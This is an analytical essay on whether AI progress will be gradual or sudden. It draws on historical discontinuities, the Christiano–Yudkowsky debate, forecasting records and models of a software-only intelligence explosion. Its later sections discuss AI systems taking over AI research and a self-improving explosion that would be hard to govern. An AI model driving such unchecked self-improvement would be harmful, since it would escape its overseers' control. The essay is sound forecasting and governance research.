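Every case followed years of earlier work. In an essay on patterns in major advances, AI Impacts reports that this is common, and that the earlier work often included notable advances that few people remember. For example, the laser of 1960 followed new electrical lamps in the 1930s and explosive flashes in the 1940s, after more than a century of slow progress in producing brighter light. Such earlier advances often reduced or eliminated the jump the researchers had expected.

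This only weakly supports the idea of long unseen progress, because technology in general sped up so much between 1700 and 2000 that almost any invention of the period would have followed unusually fast progress. The essay also gives about even odds that at least one of the four patterns it describes is mostly wrong.

### What made the change sudden

A threshold on another measure, such as the range of aeroplanes, best explains the largest jumps. The telegraph, for example, already worked on land, but it could not speed up messages between New York and London until a cable crossed the Atlantic. All four Atlantic events in AI Impacts' top ten depended on a machine or cable that could span the ocean. In language models, the equivalent is a long task that fails if any step is wrong.

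An advantage that grows with scale, like the transformer's, appears more slowly, as developers pay for larger training runs. It therefore has no single date of arrival.

Sometimes progress stays hidden until someone supplies the missing part of a combination, as DeepMind did when it used end-to-end training and correlated mutations together in AlphaFold 2. A missing part is harder to anticipate than a threshold, because there may be no measure of how close a field is to finding it.

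An overhang affects how large the jump is when the missing part arrives. AlexNet drew on an overhang, and OpenAI's faster fall in loss probably did too.

Some overhangs last until someone is willing to fund the project. Grace suggests that a weapon like the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time before 1918 but had not been worth building. The gun was inaccurate and fired a small shell, and the German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cables.

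Sempere's readers argued about whether GPT-3 was a jump of this kind. It had 175 billion parameters, when the largest earlier language model, announced by Microsoft three months before, had 17 billion. One reader called GPT-3 a textbook case of continuous progress, because its loss followed a known scaling law, and argued that a sudden rise in spending differs from a sudden advance in technology. Another replied that spending had caused several of the jumps in AI Impacts' survey too. The jump in size was in any case modest when measured in years. The record had grown from 1.5 billion to 17 billion parameters in the previous year, and at that rate the next step would have taken

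ln(175 ÷ 17) ÷ ln(17 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.96 years

so GPT-3 was about eight months early.

Secrecy and public access make a change look sudden without altering the technology. Secrecy hid the atomic bomb, OpenAI's loss figures and, between contests, academic work on protein folding. Public access made ChatGPT and Wilbur Wright's flights near Le Mans look sudden. Secrecy and public access caused much of the public's surprise in the AI cases, and would have done so even if the technology had improved at a steady rate.

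### Where the cases differ

Insiders saw some of these jumps coming and missed others. AI Impacts' essay reports that experts usually disagreed about what would work right up to a major advance. Scientists on the Manhattan Project gave widely varying estimates of the first bomb's power, and some expected it to fail completely. The teams that raced to fly the Atlantic seem to have had no comparable dispute, since they needed to extend an ability that aeroplanes already had. Specialists in protein structure could extrapolate from a long public record of scores, but AlphaFold 2 still surprised them.

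The cases also differ in whether the level of performance changed, the rate of progress, or both. The flight and the bomb changed both. In the century before 1945, the energy in a given mass of explosive rose by about 20%. By 1960, the best nuclear weapons were about a thousand times as powerful for their mass as the first ones. Progress also sped up after AlexNet's jump. Reasoning models changed mainly the rate, and OpenAI's loss has so far changed only in slope. AlphaFold 2 scored so close to perfect that its contest had little room left to show faster progress.

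Some jumps needed only one advance, while others needed several. The Atlantic flight required only more range, but the atomic bomb required an unexpected discovery and new industries to produce its fissile material. AlexNet, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer each depended on several parts working together, though the transformer's switch from recurrence to attention probably mattered most.

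## What the pattern means for forecasting AI

Forecasters draw two lessons from this history. Gradualists expect smaller effects of AI to come before larger ones, so they think anyone who extends the right trend should avoid the worst surprises. Their critics accept that some curves are smooth, but doubt that anyone can use them to predict when an important ability will arrive. In a long written exchange in September 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended the gradualist view and Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked it (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

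### Two views of smooth progress

Christiano argues that when many people compete to improve a measure, they soon find the easy improvements, and the next record is usually only a little better than the last. Worse versions of a valuable system therefore come first, because somebody can already profit from them. He expects jumps mainly where few people have tried, or in features nobody is trying to improve. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a leap is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting animals for their ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI companies do try to make their systems useful.

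He offered a test. World output, he predicted, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Gradual does not mean slow here. Christiano expects AI systems to take over AI research at about the point where they match the pace of human researchers. If AI's output had been doubling every year until then, the next doublings might take six months, three months and so on:

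6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

In theory, any number of doublings fits into that year, although physical limits would cap the number in practice. No single system has to be far ahead of the one before it.

Yudkowsky replied that an earlier version of a technology can exist without having a noticeable share of its later effect. An hour before the Chicago reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a pile that almost did, and it was useless as a source of power. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. He also doubted that investors explore every promising path. Most of the money spent on transport in 1903 did not go to anyone like the Wright brothers, so heavy spending on AI in general would not stop a small project in a neglected area from pulling ahead. Because regulation keeps new technology out of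 much of the economy, he expected world output to stay on trend until very late in AI's development.

In a second conversation, "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky," Ajeya Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about speed than they seemed to. She put Yudkowsky's range for the step from subhuman to superhuman AI at two hours to a couple of years, and the upper end is roughly what Christiano expected. They still disagreed about how much AI would already have changed the world before that step.

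#### What they made of GPT-3 and expected next

Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 among the events that had surprised gradualists, because so many abilities seemed to appear in it at once. Christiano saw it as the result of spending about a hundred times more money. They agreed that it had little economic value. Christiano called it "still really dumb", and Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is therefore almost worthless. Both were interpreting a model that was more than a year old, so we can't tell from their remarks which of them would have forecast it better. Each was partly right, since GPT-3's loss followed the published curve but its abilities could not be inferred from that loss.

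Yudkowsky also asked whether adding the transformer to graphs of performance against scale would produce an interesting jump, and Christiano said not really. He thought LSTMs were only about 3 times less efficient at modelling language, which was too low if Gundlach and colleagues' later figures of 7.9 to 29 times in small models are anywhere near right. His remark that transformers arrived before people tested the tasks on which they helped most has held up better. Yudkowsky replied that a dangerous technology could start the same way, with no big jump on existing tests but much faster improvement on tasks that few people were measuring.

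Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, to be worth less than $10 million a year at first and then to double in value every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. Christiano objected that someone who holds such a view can't claim credit afterwards whenever a leap occurs. The objection is fair, because a forecaster deserves little credit when a very wide forecast comes true, even though it may have been the honest one to make.

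Christiano also expected AI to double the pace of the whole field's progress well before machines could do the research alone. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from METR's study of Anthropic that progress there has sped up roughly twofold, mostly because of AI. If so, one company has come close to that doubling before AI can do the research alone, as a gradualist would expect. The evidence is still thin, because METR's published study is heavily redacted and nostalgebraist's explanation, a late increase in reinforcement learning, would account for much of the speed-up.

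### Byrnes's argument about a new paradigm

Steven Byrnes expects the leap to come from a different kind of AI than language models. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom", he argued that a new paradigm could stay obscure until shortly before it became far more capable than people, in which case trends in language models would give no warning.

Byrnes gives part of his reasoning in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He believes that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to doing something different, a view he associates with Christiano. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method raised the training efficiency of language models by less than a factor of 10 between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.

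He uses this gradualist-sounding premise to argue against gradual progress. If people also tune a new paradigm quickly, a nearly ideal version will soon follow the first working one. He expects this to happen even sooner because the new systems, unlike language models, would not draw their abilities from a stock of training data. They would also need very little compute, so researchers could repeat experiments much faster than they can with language models.

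AlexNet offers some support for Byrnes's view. The one neural network in the 2010 ImageNet contest did barely better than chance, and two years later another won by ten points. Later progress fits his view less well, because the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over seven years through a long series of designs. That looks like the slow accumulation he thinks is rare. He says he has not checked the ImageNet evidence and doesn't consider such analogies strong in either direction.

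The argument depends on whether an unfinished version of the new paradigm would be useful for anything. If so, companies would notice and invest, as they did with the transformer. Otherwise, only the few people working on it might know how close it was.

### The record of forecasts

#### Go

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best in the world, in March 2016.

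Christiano argues that extrapolating the trend would have forecast progress in Go better than the experts did. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit of handicap, which he uses for a fixed difference in strength.) The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, which put it close to the trend.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, was well above it. Strength in Go also has a rating scale, called Elo, on which Christiano puts the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. The new system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

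3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress, in about 5 years

That makes it 11 years early. Some of the lead came from better hardware, and ratings based on a program's games against itself exaggerate differences, so he settled on about ten years, up from his guess of five or six at the start of the discussion. Ten years would just reach AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

Yudkowsky worried that somebody had used hindsight to choose stones as the measure of Go strength because they made the result look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014. But a graph becomes a forecast only when somebody extends it and commits to the result. When Christiano said that an earlier paper had made AlphaGo easy to predict, Yudkowsky asked whether he was on record saying so.

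#### Mathematics

The clearest forecasting failure involved MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. In August 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts from experienced forecasters, who expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and not to exceed 50% until 2025. By the end of that June, Google's Minerva had scored 50.3%.

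Minerva combined further training on mathematical text, written-out reasoning and a vote among many attempts at each problem. With a single attempt it scored about 34%, so the vote explains part of its unexpectedly high score. Someone extrapolating from earlier scores could not have accounted for these methods, though researchers already knew about all three.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one formal bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. They agreed to score it by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities:

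- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano later confirmed that he had lost. He had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%.

The medal probably didn't justify so large an update. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Christiano had called the bet a poor test of extrapolation because there was hardly a trend to extend and few people had worked on the problem. Yudkowsky didn't expect the medal either, putting the odds at only one in six.

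A forum post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* (2025), claims that METR's time horizons could have been used to predict the gold medal result. OpenAI's o3 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 20 minutes. The post assumes nine more months of progress with a doubling every three months, which gives 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes contestants have per problem. A reply rightly warns about adjusting the method after the event, since the three-month figure is itself an adjustment for mathematics. With Greenblatt's estimate of 135 days per doubling, the same calculation gives about 81 minutes, which is short of the 90 needed.

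#### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a larger test, 421 survey respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
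| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks. They did worst on Cybench. Among those who explained their forecasts, several stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending past scores, and many expected companies to keep good results quiet, which may be why they did worst there.

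The revenue forecasts were wrong for a different reason. The starting figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents underestimated this growth even though most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

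In 2026, extending a trend worked for one measure and failed for another. The ECI stayed close to its faster trend line up to June, although many people had expected capability scores to rise more slowly as reasoning training became expensive to scale up. But a forecast that extended the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss from January would have been two to seven years behind by November.

Christiano thinks trend extrapolation works "extraordinarily well relative to other kinds of forecasting". Yudkowsky replies that Moravec correctly predicted the growth of computing power in 1988, but his graph did not show when anyone would find the algorithms to make that power intelligent. The record fits both remarks. Extrapolating trends has worked well for predicting the next value of the quantity being tracked, but much less well for predicting a new method or what people will pay for.

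### A simple model of random breakthroughs

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate, as calls reach a telephone exchange. If there were *n* of them in the 14 years from 2012, the chance of at least one more within *t* years is

chance = 1 − e^(−*n* × *t* ÷ 14)

With three breakthroughs and two years, the exponent is −3 × 2 ÷ 14 = −0.43, and the chance is 35%.

| Breakthroughs counted | Average gap | Chance of another within two years |
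|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 13% |
| 3 | 4.7 years | 35% |
| 6 | 2.3 years | 58% |

All three counts are defensible. Someone who requires ten years of progress at once might count only AlphaFold 2. Someone who counts changes in what most of the field works on might choose AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning models. Adding AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss makes six. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore give forecasts of 13% and 58%, so a forecast of "another breakthrough" means little unless the forecaster says what would count as one.

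The answer would be imprecise even if everyone agreed on a definition. Three events are a small sample, and a 90% confidence interval for the underlying rate gives chances from 11% to 67%. The choice of starting date also raises the estimate. People choose 2012 because AlexNet appeared then, so the period is certain to contain at least one breakthrough. Leaving AlexNet out lowers the chance to 25%.

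The rate of breakthroughs probably isn't constant either. Far more people and chips work on AI than in 2012, and AI systems now contribute. If that doubled the rate, three past breakthroughs would imply a 58% chance, the same as six at the old rate. But easy discoveries may be running out. Breakthroughs may also come in clusters, because they depend on one another. Reasoning models are built on transformers, for example, and AlphaFold 2 used attention.

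The model also counts a nine-month step and a ten-year jump equally, and it requires a single date for each, which the transformer lacks. Roughly one technology in ten has had a century-sized jump, but this historical base rate doesn't solve these problems because it covers a technology's whole history and gives little information about any particular two years.

### Possible warning signs

Testing a new method at several scales is the most direct way to spot another breakthrough like the transformer. If the method improves faster with scale than existing ones, it may overtake them, even if it is still behind at the sizes tested.

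Outside researchers can only partly test which methods depend on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* used published models to help decide this. For their own experiments, the researchers could afford to test multi-headed attention but not a full mixture-of-experts design, whose gain may grow with scale. The companies that can afford such tests seldom publish the results.

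Published loss curves can reveal a change in pace, but only if they appear promptly. OpenAI published its own about nine months after its loss began falling faster. Loss curves also would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models, which barely changed the loss. And since nobody can yet tell from a loss which abilities a model will have, even a forecast like Pachocki's does little to help outsiders prepare. Loss curves would be more useful if companies published them with training compute and scores on a fixed set of difficult tasks.

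Secrecy is harder to interpret. Flyorov could infer an atomic bomb project from silence because physicists normally published their results. AI companies already withhold most of their methods, so their silence is weak evidence of a breakthrough. It would be more informative if researchers who used to write openly about a subject suddenly stopped publishing on it. Staff moves are even weaker evidence, because a company might transfer its best researchers to a secret project either because the project is working or because it is in trouble. Such moves did not reliably warn outsiders in any of the cases above.

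Where a threshold is likely, the best sign that it is approaching is progress on the limiting factor, such as range for aeroplanes. For language models, the closest equivalents are the length of tasks they can complete and their success when given hints. Neither measure would help forecast the kind of paradigm Byrnes has in mind.

### Whether software alone could set off an explosion

The evidence on scale also bears on a specific forecast, that AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion by improving their own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Such an explosion would be quicker and harder to govern than one that needed new factories. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of it turn on one number:

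*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as much AI research labour, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each round achieves less than the one before, so progress fizzles out.

The objection is that past estimates of *r* are too high. When a method's advantage grows with compute, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from extra chips, which would not be added during a software-only explosion.

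Davidson accepts the logic but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with a recent predecessor. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3 times. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the corrected gain is 2.5 times.

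Even this correction could matter if *r* is close to 1. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so in Davidson's example the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter:

ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.33 ≈ 0.76

An estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.91, and the forecast would change from an explosion to a fizzle.

The true position may be about that close. Karthik Tadepalli found a software explosion in 49% of the simulations he ran for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor.

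A second objection is that researchers found the 2026 methods while their experiments were growing. Davidson's correction does not remove this objection, because retraining with those methods on less compute still depends on their having been found. In an earlier estimate, Davidson lowered his figure for *r* partly because each new scale of hardware may have offered easy discoveries that nobody could look for before. Forethought adds that large experiments make such discoveries hard to miss. By 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, but AI researchers confined to small experiments might overlook the transformer's successor.

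The same premise can support the opposite forecast. Forethought argues that if larger scales open up new kinds of improvement, an explosion that began after compute had grown much more could yield many methods that are out of reach today.

Davidson notes that the speed-up at Anthropic came without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme claims that compute is a bottleneck. But compute was still growing, so this was not a test of what happens when that growth stops. He considers later bottlenecks very plausible and thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

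Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) emphasises that AI companies hold the data that would narrow the disagreement. Davidson wants them to publish the comparison in his example, which would require training a model with the newest methods at the previous year's scale. To address the second objection, a company would also have to record how large an experiment its researchers needed to recognise each improvement.
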